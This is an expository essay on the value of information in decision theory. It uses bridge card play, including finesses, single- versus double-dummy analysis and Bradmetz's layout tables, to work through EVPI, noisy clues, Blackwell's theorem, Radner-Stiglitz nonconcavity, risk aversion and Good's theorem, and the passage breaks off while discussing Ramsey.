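# The value of information when the state is hidden, and how reasoning under hidden information differs from analysis with all cards visible

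## Hidden states and the card-play problem used throughout

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something, such as the result of a medical test or a geological survey, before making a choice. It is a standard topic in decision theory, statistics and economics. Card games raise the same problem in a compact form, since players must choose their cards while some of the hands are hidden. Contract bridge, a trick-taking game for four, suits the study of this problem because play with hidden cards can be compared directly with play when every card is visible. In *GIB*, an account of the bridge program of that name, Ginsberg (2011) reported that a 1990s desktop computer could work out the best play of a full deal, with every card face up, in about a second. A player at the table sees about half the cards and must choose a line of play that suits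 the various ways the rest might lie, so the best play with every card visible is often no guide to what the player should do.

### One choice, two states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. A *state* is a full description of the unseen facts that affect the result; here, either it rains or it stays dry. The walker has two possible acts, taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. Each act leads to an outcome in each state, and the *payoff* is a number that measures how much she wants that outcome. She does not know the state, but she has a *probability distribution* over the states, which assigns each one a probability so that they add up to 1.

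| | It rains (0.6) | It stays dry (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The *expected payoff* of an act is the average of its payoffs, with each state weighted by its probability. Leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it gives 5 whatever happens. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected payoff, so she takes it.

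The payoffs have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Suppose that being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet is worth 2 and being dry and free is worth 8. The order of the three outcomes has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected payoff, 4.4 against 4. Decision theorists get these numbers by asking about gambles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains with three holidays. If someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In card play, the payoffs come mostly from the scoring rules.

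### Why states that look alike get the same move

A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies an act for every situation the player can distinguish. If the walker can see the weather before she leaves, she can distinguish two situations and has two acts in each, so she has four strategies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only in rain, or take it only in dry weather. If she cannot see the weather, she can't distinguish the two situations, so she has only two strategies, which are to take the umbrella or leave it.

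*Game Theory 2024*, a set of university lectures (Endriss, 2024), gives the general version. An *information set* is the group of all positions that a player cannot tell apart when it is her turn, and a strategy assigns one move to the whole group. Endriss points out that one can equally well start from the game with everything visible and add that "certain strategies are not permitted". The positions and payoffs do not change. Game programmers call the mistake of allowing these forbidden strategies *strategy fusion*.

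The prohibition needs no enforcement, because the walker cannot carry out the plan "take it only in rain" without some evidence at the moment of choice, such as a dark cloud or a forecast. If she has that evidence, she can tell the two states apart, so they were never in one information set. If she lacks it, all her evidence is the same in both states, so any reasoning that leads her to take the umbrella in one also leads her to take it in the other. Endriss also requires the player to have the same moves available throughout an information set, since otherwise she could work out where she was from the list of moves. Tossing a coin does not let her carry out the plan either. The coin is as likely to come up "take it" in rain as in sunshine, so her expected payoff is between 4 and 5.

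### The two values

Write *s* for a state, *p(s)* for its probability, *a* for an act (or a strategy, where there are several moves to plan) and *u(a, s)* for the payoff of *a* when the state is *s*. Two quantities matter:

**Hidden-state value** = max over *a* of [ sum over *s* of *p(s) u(a, s)* ]

**Visible-card value** = sum over *s* of [ *p(s)* × max over *a* of *u(a, s)* ]

The two expressions differ only in the order of "max" (choosing the best act) and "sum" (averaging over the states). For the hidden-state value, the walker averages each act over the weather and then chooses once, which gives her the larger of 5 and 4, or 5. For the visible-card value, she chooses the best act in each state, the umbrella in rain and free hands in the dry, and then averages the results to get 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The difference of 2 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

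The visible-card value is always at least as high as the value with the state hidden. In each state, an act fixed in advance does no better than the best act for that state, so it does no better on average either. The two values are equal when a single act is best, or tied for best, in every state with nonzero probability. Otherwise, no permitted strategy can achieve the visible-card value on average.

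### The bridge that is needed

Four players hold 13 cards each and play in two partnerships, North and South against East and West. They play 13 *tricks*. In each trick, one player leads a card and the others add one each, clockwise, following suit if they can. The highest card of the trump suit wins, or the highest card of the suit led if no one plays a trump. The winner leads to the next trick.

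Before play begins, the players hold an auction, bidding for the right to name trumps or to play without them. The last bid becomes the *contract*, a commitment by one side to win at least a stated number of tricks, from seven to thirteen. One member of that side is the *declarer*. The opponent on declarer's left leads the first card, and then declarer's partner lays their whole hand face up on the table. Both that hand and that player are called *dummy*, and declarer chooses the cards from both hands. The other two players are the *defenders*. Bridge diagrams usually make South the declarer and North the dummy, so when South leads, West plays just before dummy and East just after. Ginsberg explains that a side scores points for making its contract, with only small bonuses for extra tricks, and loses points for failing. For many purposes, a payoff of 1 if the contract makes and 0 if it fails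 is enough.

A *finesse* is a play that gains if a particular defender holds a missing card. Suppose dummy has the ace and queen of spades, and a defender has the king. Declarer leads a low spade from the South hand, West plays low, and declarer plays dummy's queen. If West has the king, the queen wins, and the ace will win later. If East has the king, it beats the queen. If West had played the king on the first spade, dummy's ace would have beaten it, and the queen would have become a winner.

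Sometimes declarer can finesse in either direction, and then has to guess:

| Hand | Spades |
|---|---|
| Dummy (North) | K 10 3 |
| Declarer (South) | A J 2 |

Suppose the contract depends on winning all three spade tricks, with the queen missing. Declarer can win the ace and lead the jack, playing low from dummy if West plays low, which works if West has the queen. Or declarer can win dummy's king and lead low towards the ace and jack, playing the jack if East plays low, which works if East has the queen. (This ignores the small chance that the queen falls under the first high card.) There are two states, queen with West and queen with East, each with probability 1/2 if declarer knows nothing more. Each finesse wins in one state and loses in the other, so the hidden-state value is 1/2. A declarer who can see the queen always finesses the right way, so the visible-card value is 1.

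In Ginsberg's version of this problem, declarer also has a clever line of play elsewhere in the deal that makes the contract no matter who holds the queen. With that line available, the hidden-state value also rises to 1, so seeing the queen would not improve declarer's result. Taking either finesse is then a plain mistake, even on the deals where it works.

The information sets in bridge change as the play goes on, and a strategy can depend only on what declarer has seen so far. Declarer can plan to win dummy's king and lead low, then play the ace if East plays the queen and the jack if not, since declarer sees East's card before choosing. "Finesse against whichever defender has the queen" is not a strategy, because nothing declarer can see shows which defender has it.

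### Single dummy and double dummy

The glossary of The Bridge World, a bridge magazine, defines *single dummy* analysis as based on seeing only the dummy and one's own cards, and *double dummy* analysis as based on seeing all four hands. It also lists *double-dummy* as a slang verb meaning to criticise someone's play as though they had been able to see all the cards.

In card play, a state is a *layout*, which specifies the cards each defender holds. When dummy comes down, declarer has seen 27 cards (two hands and the opening lead). The defender who led holds 12 of the other 25, so there are 5,200,300 possible layouts. The bidding makes some of these unlikely, but declarer still needs one strategy for all that remain.

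In practice, players group layouts together. In *Theory of the Play of a Suit at Bridge*, Bradmetz illustrates this with four groups, which he calls worlds, and three strategies for playing a suit. The table entries are tricks won. The last column, added here to his figures, gives the best result in each row.

| Layout (probability) | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Best if visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
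| World 1 (0.20) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| World 2 (0.30) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| World 3 (0.15) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| World 4 (0.35) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected tricks | 3.15 | 3.25 | 3.40 | 4.30 |

Strategy 3 has the best average, so the hidden-state value is 3.4 tricks. The visible-card value is 4.3 tricks. A player must see the cards to gain the extra 0.9 of a trick, because that requires playing strategy 2 in world 2 and strategy 3 in worlds 1 and 3.

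The answer also depends on declarer's goal. Suppose the contract needs a fixed number of tricks from this suit and nothing else counts. For three tricks, strategy 1 is best, with a 0.80 chance of success, and for four tricks, strategy 3 is best, with a 0.70 chance. A declarer who could see the layout would succeed every time in both cases. For five tricks, strategy 2 is best, but it succeeds only in world 2, which has probability 0.30. No strategy wins five tricks in any other world, so the visible-card value is also 0.30, and declarer gains nothing here from seeing the defenders' hands.

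Real suits behave the same way. Bradmetz compares two plays with A J 3 2 opposite K 9 5 4. Winning the ace and then leading low towards the king and nine produces at least three tricks against every layout, but four only 19.78% of the time. Leading low towards the jack, to finesse against the queen, produces four tricks 36.74% of the time but fewer than three in just under 3% of cases. A declarer who needs three tricks should choose the first play, which players call a safety play, and one who needs four should finesse.

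### Learning from a card that did not appear

Probabilities of layouts change as the defenders play, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let H be a hypothesis about the layout and E something that declarer has just seen. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), with P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true:

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / [ P(H) P(E | H) + P(not H) P(E | not H) ]

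In an example from Ginsberg, declarer leads a five, and West, who may or may not have the king of the suit, does not play the king. According to the program's analysis, holding back the king would be a mistake in 80% of the layouts where West has it. Suppose West avoids that mistake, holds the king back in the other 20%, and had an even chance of having it at the start. In 100 such deals, West has the king in 50 and plays it in 40 of them. That leaves 10 deals in which West has the king and keeps it, and 50 in which West never had it. When West does not play the king, the probability that West has it therefore drops from 1/2 to 10/60, or 1/6.

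Ginsberg puts the odds against West holding the king at 4 to 1, from 80 against 20. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives 5 to 1, because West fails to play the king 20% of the time when holding it and 100% of the time when not. The result depends on the assumption about how West plays. Against a weaker player who would hold the king back half the time, the odds are 2 to 1.

The updated probabilities are declarer's *belief state*, and they go into the same two formulas. If one line of play wins only when West has the king and another wins only when East has it, the hidden-state value rises from 1/2 before West plays to 5/6 afterwards. The visible-card value is 1 both before and after.

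Some cards barely change the probabilities. In the finesse with the ace and queen in dummy, West plays low with or without the king, unless the king is West's only spade. A low card is therefore about equally likely under both hypotheses, and declarer still has a nearly even guess between dummy's queen and ace.

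## What it is worth to learn the state, in full or in part

For a declarer with a two-way guess for the queen of spades, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 1/2, the gap between the visible-card value and the hidden-state value. No information about the state can be worth more than the EVPI to a single decision-maker. Most real information is worth less because it rules out only some of the states or is sometimes wrong.

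### The clairvoyant

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, introduced a figure called the clairvoyant in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *The Economics of Decision Making* (Rice, 1974), a thesis Howard supervised, defines the clairvoyant as someone who knows the exact value of any uncertain variable. A decision-maker can ask the clairvoyant a question before acting, and the value of the answer is the most she should be willing to pay for it.

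In Howard's example, a company bids for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company knows neither its own cost nor the lowest rival bid. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million, the company's best bid is $1.25 million, which wins three times in eight and earns $281,250 on average. If the clairvoyant reveals the rival bid, the company can bid just below it whenever the rival bid is above the average cost of $500,000. This doubles the expected profit, so learning the rival bid is worth $281,250. Learning the cost instead is worth only about $10,400, because the company would change its bid only slightly, to between $1 million and $1.5 million.

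Before Howard, Schlaifer measured the value of information by the expected gain in money (1959), and Raiffa and Schlaifer measured it by the gain in expected utility (1961), according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Howard used the buying price. The three measures give the same value when the decision-maker cares only about the average amount of money, as the bidding company does here.

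### Regret on the four layouts

EVPI can also be read as a measure of regret. The *regret* of a strategy in a given state is the amount by which it falls short of the best strategy for that state. These are the regrets, in tricks, for Bradmetz's table of four layouts (his "worlds") and three strategies:

| Layout (probability) | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 (0.20) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
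| Layout 2 (0.30) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Layout 3 (0.15) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layout 4 (0.35) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected regret | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

A strategy's expected tricks and expected regret always add up to the visible-card value, 4.30. Strategy 3 has the highest average, 3.40 tricks, so it has the lowest expected regret, 0.90 of a trick. That regret is the EVPI, and all of it comes from layout 2.

If declarer only needs a fixed number of tricks, the EVPI is the increase in the probability of making the contract, which is 0.20 for three tricks, 0.30 for four and 0 for five.

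Real bridge scores reward both making the contract and taking extra tricks. In another of Bradmetz's examples, declarer scores 620 for making four spades, 650 for making it with an extra trick, and −100 for failing by one. The better of two strategies fails in a layout with probability 0.18 and misses the extra trick in another with probability 0.30. Its expected regret, and so the EVPI, is 0.18 × 720 + 0.30 × 30 = 138.6 points, of which 129.6 come from avoiding failure.

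### Clues that rule out some layouts

Suppose declarer can learn only whether the true layout is layout 2. If it is, strategy 2 wins five tricks. If it isn't, strategy 3 wins four tricks in every remaining layout. The average is 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 4 = 4.30 tricks, the same as with all the cards visible, so this one answer is worth the full 0.90 tricks.

The general method is to find the best strategy after each possible result of the clue, average those payoffs over the results, and subtract what declarer could expect without the clue. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, writes this as

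value of clue = E[ max over *a* of E[ *u(a, s)* | result ] ] − max over *a* of E[ *u(a, s)* ]

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given". When the clue is a test or a sample, the usual name for this quantity is the *expected value of sample information*. With a clue that reveals the state it equals the EVPI. It is never negative here, since declarer can ignore the clue.

With the clue "layout 4 or not", strategy 3 wins four tricks if the layout is 4, which contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 to the average. Otherwise, strategy 2 is best over the other three layouts and contributes 0.20 × 3 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.55. The total is 3.95 tricks, so the clue is worth 0.55.

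Learning whether the layout is 3 is worth nothing. Strategy 3 is best if it is and ties with strategy 2 for best if it isn't, so declarer can play strategy 3 either way. Learning whether the layout is 1 is worth 0.15, because if it isn't, declarer does best to switch to strategy 1, which had the worst average of the three at the start.

The next table also shows the value of each clue when the contract needs a fixed number of tricks, and the amount of information in each clue in bits.

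| Clue | Bits | Worth in tricks | Worth if three tricks needed | Worth if four tricks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 or not | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Layout 2 or not | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Layout 3 or not | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layout 4 or not | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The exact layout | 1.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Whether a clue is useful depends on the player's aim. Learning whether the cards are in layout 4 is worth more than half a trick to a declarer who wants as many tricks as possible. It is worth nothing to a declarer who needs exactly four, because strategy 3 gives the second declarer the best chance after either answer.

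The value of two clues together need not equal the sum of their separate values. A declarer who learns both whether the layout is 3 and whether it is 4 gains 0.70 of a trick, although the first answer alone is worth 0 and the second 0.55. Once declarer knows that the layout is not 4, the best play is strategy 2, and learning that the layout is 3 would then change that play. By contrast, learning whether the layout is 4 adds nothing for a declarer who already knows whether it is 2. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits Samson and colleagues with the general result that information from two independent sources may be worth more than, less than or the same as the sum of the separate values. In Howard's bidding problem, learning both the rival bid and the cost is worth about $302,100, some $10,400 more than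 the sum of their separate values.

### Value and bits

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits, where *p* is the probability of a yes. It carries the most, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. The answer to "layout 4 or not" carries more bits than the answer to "layout 2 or not" because layout 4's probability, 0.35, is closer to one half than layout 2's, 0.30. But the answer about layout 4 is worth 0.35 of a trick less.

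Howard raised this objection to using Shannon's formula to measure value. The formula contains only probabilities, so it leaves out what the decision-maker stands to win or lose. In the table, 0.61 bits of information about layout 3 are worth nothing.

The mismatch can be larger than that. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that translates easily into card play. There are three layouts, A, B and C, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One play wins only in layout B, another wins only in layout C, and nothing wins in layout A. Declarer can have one of two clues. Each has two equally likely results, which lead to these probabilities:

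| Clue and result | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clue, result 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First clue, result 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Second clue, result 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second clue, result 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With no clue, declarer plays for layout B and wins 3/8 of the time. With the first clue, declarer plays for B after result 0 and for C after result 1, and wins half the time either way. With the second clue, declarer wins 1/4 of the time after result 0 and 1/2 after result 1, which averages to 3/8 again. The first clue is therefore worth 1/8 and the second is worth nothing, even though the second carries more information (about 0.66 bits against 0.31). The second clue mostly reveals whether the layout is A, where declarer loses anyway.

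Bits can still be useful if the calculation also includes the payoffs. *The Value of Information and Circular Settings* (Behringer and Belavkin, 2023) builds on Shannon and the Russian theorist Ruslan Stratonovich to get a single number that takes preferences into account. Stratonovich fixed a number of bits and asked how much the best possible clue of that size could raise the expected payoff. On Bradmetz's table, gaining the whole 0.90 of a trick requires at least 0.88 bits, and the clue "layout 2 or not" achieves it with exactly that many. This calculation uses the payoffs as well as the probabilities, so it does not contradict Howard.

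### Clues that can be wrong

Suppose West has the missing queen with probability 0.7, and the contract depends on finding it. Declarer can get a clue that points to the right defender with probability *q*, whichever defender holds the queen. Without the clue, declarer plays West for the queen and succeeds 70% of the time. A declarer who always follows the clue succeeds with probability *q*. The clue is therefore worth *q* − 0.7 if *q* is more than 0.7, and nothing otherwise.

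With an accuracy of 0.6, for example, a clue pointing to East lowers the probability that West has the queen from 0.70 to 0.61, so declarer should still play West for the queen. With an accuracy of 0.8, the same clue lowers the probability to 0.37, so declarer plays East for the queen, and the clue is worth 0.1. If the two defenders were initially equally likely to have the queen, any accuracy *q* above one half would help, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the value in that case as *q* − 1/2.

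A clue that is worthless alone can help in combination with another. If West has the queen with probability 0.7, a single clue with an accuracy of 0.65 would not change declarer's play. But if two independent clues of that accuracy both point to East, the probability that East has the queen is almost 0.6, and declarer should play East for it instead. Having both clues raises declarer's overall chance of success by about 0.04.

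The opposite happens in one of the textbook's exercises. The starting chances are even and each clue is right 3/4 of the time, so one clue raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4. A second clue doesn't raise it further. If the two clues agree, declarer makes the same choice as after the first, and if they disagree, declarer is back to an even guess. A third clue helps because declarer can follow the majority, which succeeds about 84% of the time.

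Bickel shows that a quick estimate of what imperfect information is worth can be far off. In one example, an oil company can either walk away with nothing or drill a well that is worth $10 million on average. The well's possible values follow a normal curve whose standard deviation is $20 million. If the company cares only about average value, perfect information is worth $3.96 million to it, because the information would sometimes save it from drilling a bad well. The company is considering a seismic survey that costs $2 million and whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. Bickel has found that students and practitioners are often persuaded by the argument that such a survey is half as good as perfect information and so worth half as much, or about $2 million.

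Bickel's formula gives only $0.83 million. If *c* is the mean divided by the standard deviation (here 0.5), σ the standard deviation and *r* the correlation, the survey is worth

*r*σ [ φ(*c*/*r*) − (*c*/*r*) Φ(−*c*/*r*) ]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point under it. A weak survey rarely gives a result bad enough to stop the company from drilling, and only such results have any value. The same formula shows that a survey with a correlation 25% higher, 0.625, would be worth about $1.50 million, or 80% more.

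### When one clue is better for every decision

The value of the clues so far has depended on the decision-maker's aim. But in some pairs, one clue is at least as valuable as the other for every decision. For example, two independent readings from a test are never worth less than one, because the decision-maker can ignore the second.

Forgetting is an example of what statisticians call *garbling*. Clue A is a garbled copy of clue B if someone who knew nothing about the state except B's result could use it to produce a result with the same probabilities as A's in every state. She might merge some of B's results or add random errors.

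*Blackwell's theorem* states that clue B is at least as good as clue A for every decision problem and every starting belief exactly when A is a garbled copy of B. David Blackwell compared clues, which statisticians call experiments, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Sherman and Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

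Rauh and colleagues explain that one half of the theorem is easy to prove. If A is a garbled copy of B, a decision-maker who has B can garble its result herself and then act as she would on A. This gives her the same expected payoff as A would, and she may do better.

For the other half, we must show that if A is not a garbled copy of B, then A is worth strictly more than B in some decision problem. This sketch assumes finitely many states and results. The decision-maker has one act for each possible result of A. With A, she can choose the act that matches the result, which produces a pattern of probabilities for the acts in each state. With B, she can produce exactly the patterns that are garbled copies of B. These form a convex set, because tossing a coin to choose between two plans produces the average of their patterns. A's pattern is outside this set, so a plane separates it from the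 set. The plane gives a weight for each act in each state, and A's pattern has a higher weighted total than any pattern she can produce with B. Dividing each weight by the probability of its state gives payoffs that make A worth strictly more than B.

The sketch uses a third way to state the theorem, which is that B is better than A when every strategy available with A is also available with B. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this version with the other two.

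"At least as good" allows for ties, as in the textbook exercise, where two readings were no better than one for an even guess. But suppose declarer has another line of play that succeeds 80% of the time, whoever has the queen. One reading with an accuracy of 3/4 is now worthless, since following it is worse than taking the other line. Two such readings agree 5/8 of the time, and when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. A declarer who follows them when they agree and otherwise takes the 80% line succeeds about 86% of the time.

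Many pairs of clues can't be ranked without knowing the payoffs. Suppose that each defender is equally likely to have the queen. The first clue is that West, when holding the queen, accidentally shows it in nine deals out of ten. The second is that East does the same. If declarer gains 2 for placing the queen correctly when West has it and 1 when East has it, the expected payoff is 1.40 with the first clue and 1.45 with the second. Rauh and colleagues give the same figures for an equivalent pair. If the payoffs are swapped, the first clue is worth more than the second.

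Neither clue is a garbled copy of the other. The first sometimes proves that West has the queen. With the second, when West has the queen, declarer sees only that East did not show it. This also happens in one in ten of the deals where East has the queen, so no garbling can turn it into proof. Blackwell showed that when there are only two states, one can compare clues by their rates of two kinds of error, such as wrongly placing the queen with West and wrongly placing it with East. These two clues lead to opposite kinds of error.

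On Bradmetz's table, learning whether the layout was 4 was at least as good for every aim as learning whether it was 1. Blackwell's theorem still does not rank these two clues, because a spectator with a bet on layout 1 would prefer the second. When clues only rule out layouts, one clue is better than another for every decision only if it divides the layouts more finely.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

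In the example with the queen, a clue with an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and improving it has no value until its accuracy reaches 0.7. Whitmeyer (2024) describes the general pattern in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are finitely many acts worth considering, each is best over a whole region of beliefs. Information has no value if it leaves the decision-maker's beliefs in the region where they started.

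Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can have no marginal value, even when the best act changes smoothly with beliefs. *Marginal value* here means the value of a very small amount of information divided by that amount. Suppose an unknown quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a forecaster names a number and loses the square of her error. With no clue, she names 1/2 and loses 1/4. With a clue that is right with probability 1/2 + *t*, she names 1/2 + *t* or 1/2 − *t* and loses 1/4 − *t*² on average, so the clue is worth *t*². Raising the clue's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth 0.0001, and raising it to 0.60 is worth 0.01, a hundred times as much for ten times the improvement. A weak clue is worth so little because it changes her best forecast only slightly, and a slight change near the best forecast barely affects her average loss.

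If accuracy costs a fixed price per unit of *t*, the forecaster should buy either perfect accuracy or none. Perfect accuracy (*t* = 1/2) is worth 1/4, so she should buy it if the price per unit is below 1/2 and buy nothing if it is above. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, list the consequences that Radner and Stiglitz drew: demand jumps as the price changes, people do not buy small quantities, and they tend to specialise in producing information. The "nonconcavity" in the titles means that, at least over some range, each extra unit of information is worth more than the last, whereas economists usually expect the first unit of a good to be worth the most.

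Radner and Stiglitz's theorem assumes finitely many states and results, and a parameter that sets the amount of information, with zero meaning none. The probability of each result must change smoothly as the parameter moves away from zero. The theorem also requires a best plan that changes continuously with the parameter and, at zero, prescribes the same act after every result. Chade and Schlee extended the theorem beyond the finite case and gave examples in which it fails.

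One failure occurs when the decision-maker is undecided at the start. If each defender is equally likely to have the queen, declarer is indifferent between the two finesses and the slightest clue settles the choice. The clue's value is *q* − 1/2, which rises at a constant rate from *q* = 1/2. Another failure occurs when clues are rare but decisive. Suppose again that West has the queen with probability 0.7, and declarer sees it in one deal out of a hundred. That is worth 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, and seeing it in two deals is worth twice as much. The first failure arises because a tiny change in belief makes a large change in the act, and the second because the change in belief, though rare, is large.

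Whether the first unit of information is worth the most also depends on how the quantity of information is measured. In one estimation problem from the textbook, the state and the noise in each reading both follow normal curves with variance 1. By the textbook's formula, the average of *n* readings is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one reading, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three, so the first reading adds the most. If the buyer instead gets a single reading, equal to *k* times the state plus noise, and chooses *k*, the value is *k*²/(1 + *k*²), and a small increase in *k* from zero adds almost nothing. Chade and Schlee suggest that the first version suits a consumer learning about a product's quality, but is less suitable for a firm learning about demand by changing its price.

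Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units of information does not remove the problem. If the first small amount of information has a positive marginal cost and no marginal value, and some larger amount is worth buying, then value minus cost falls before it rises. This dip remains in any units, because the cost has to be converted to the new units as well.

Whitmeyer's criticism is about which clues the buyer can choose. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, for example by the reduction in Shannon's uncertainty, and lets the buyer have the most useful clue of each size. The marginal value is then positive from the start and never rises as the amount grows. This is because tossing a coin to choose between two clues yields the average of their values and no more than the average of their sizes, so the best clue of the average size is worth at least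 the average value. In the 0.7 example, if she could have only a small amount of information, she would choose a rare glimpse of the queen over a frequent but unreliable hint. If an adversary chose the least useful clue of each size instead, a small amount would be worth nothing from almost any starting belief.

The theorem applies to information that shifts the odds only slightly, as most of the defenders' low cards do. It does not show that a little information is always worthless. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition that depends only on how quickly the clue becomes informative. When this condition holds, the marginal value is zero whatever the decision-maker wants.

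### How attitude to risk changes the value

All of these values are averages, which is enough for a declarer who wants to make as many contracts as possible. Risk-averse people, however, do not value a gamble by its average payoff. A common model gives a sum *x* the utility 1 − e^(−*x*/*R*), where the *risk tolerance* *R* is roughly the largest amount for which the person would accept an even chance of winning *R* or losing half of *R*.

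Being more risk-averse can raise or lower the value of information, because it can also make the decision-maker avoid the gamble that the information is about. Bickel cites Hilton's 1981 proof that there is no general rule. In Bickel's own example, risk aversion raises the value. With a risk tolerance of $100 million, the oil company values perfect information at $4.90 million, against $3.96 million if it cared only about the average. His formula for noisy information puts the seismic survey at about $1.26 million, up from $0.83 million but still less than it costs.

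*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example in which the same attitude to risk has both effects. Department 1 of a company can accept a gamble that wins or loses $1,000 with equal chances, or turn it down and get nothing. Department 2 can take $1,000 for certain or a gamble that wins $2,000 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses $2,000. Each department can find out how its gamble would end before it chooses. For a risk tolerance of $3,000, the article's payoffs give these figures:

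| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as the best choice without information | $0 | $1,261 |
| Sure amount as good as choosing with free information | $459 | $1,884 |
| Buying price of the information | $459 | $623 |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Value if only the average mattered | $500 | $300 |

Risk aversion lowers the value of the information for department 1, which would turn down the gamble without it, but more than doubles the value for department 2, which would otherwise accept a one-in-ten chance of a large loss.

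The two measures also rank the information differently. Department 2's information has the higher buying price, but department 1's adds more expected utility, because an extra dollar adds less utility for someone who already expects more. Department 2 gains $623 on top of $1,261, which adds less utility than the $459 department 1 gains starting from $0.

Within a single decision problem, the two measures always rank information in the same order for anyone with this kind of utility. The article proves that across several problems, they are sure to agree only if the company cares about nothing but the average. It therefore advises companies not to compare information across departments by the gain in expected utility. If a department's results are independent of the rest of the company's, its buying price is the same whether the department or headquarters calculates it, but the gain in utility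 generally differs.

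## Why free information should never hurt, and when the proof fails

In the bridge examples, a clue never had a negative value, because declarer could ignore it. The general result is the *value of information theorem*, which philosophers often call Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. According to this theorem, making a free observation before choosing is at least as good on average as choosing now, by the decision-maker's present probabilities. Ahmed and Salow (2019), in *Don't Look Now*, sum up the advice with the proverb "look before you leap", provided that looking is free.

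The words "on average" are needed because true information can mislead. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy, and someone has to decide whether to go out. The table's last row and column are additions to Pettigrew's figures.

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
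| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Find out whether it is raining, then choose | 14 | 6 | 8 | 9.33 |

With no information, she stays in. If she learns that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so she goes. This true finding leaves her 2 worse off on a windy day than if she had never looked, but 6 better off on a sunny day, and the gain outweighs the loss.

### The proof

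Write *e* for a possible finding and *p(s, e)* for the probability that the state is *s* and she makes finding *e*.

1. Let *b* be an act that is best now. Choosing now is worth the sum over *s* of *p(s) u(b, s)*.
2. She will make exactly one finding, so *p(s)* is the sum over *e* of *p(s, e)*. Choosing now is therefore worth the sum over *e* of [ sum over *s* of *p(s, e) u(b, s)* ].
3. After finding *e*, she gives state *s* the probability *p(s, e)*/*p(e)* and chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. When we weight that payoff by *p(e)*, the chance of making the finding, the two *p(e)* terms cancel. Looking first is therefore worth the sum over *e* of [ max over *a* of sum over *s* of *p(s, e) u(a, s)* ].
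4. For every finding, the bracket in step 3 is at least as large as the bracket in step 2, because *b* is one of the acts she can still choose. Adding up the brackets gives the theorem.

Looking first is strictly better if some finding with positive probability would make *b* worse than another act. In the weather example, the bracket for "not raining" rises from 5.33 to 6.67, and the bracket for "raining" stays at 2.67. If several acts tie for best now, looking first is strictly better if some finding would make one of them inferior, as when declarer has a two-way guess for a queen.

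### From Ramsey to Good

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had the idea that free information should never hurt. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes two unpublished manuscript pages in which Ramsey drew a curve showing the expected payoff of the best act for each probability of a proposition. The curve bends upwards. If an observation will move the probability to one of two new values, the average payoff after looking lies on the straight line joining the points on the curve at those values. The payoff from choosing now lies on the curve below that line, and the vertical gap is the value of looking.

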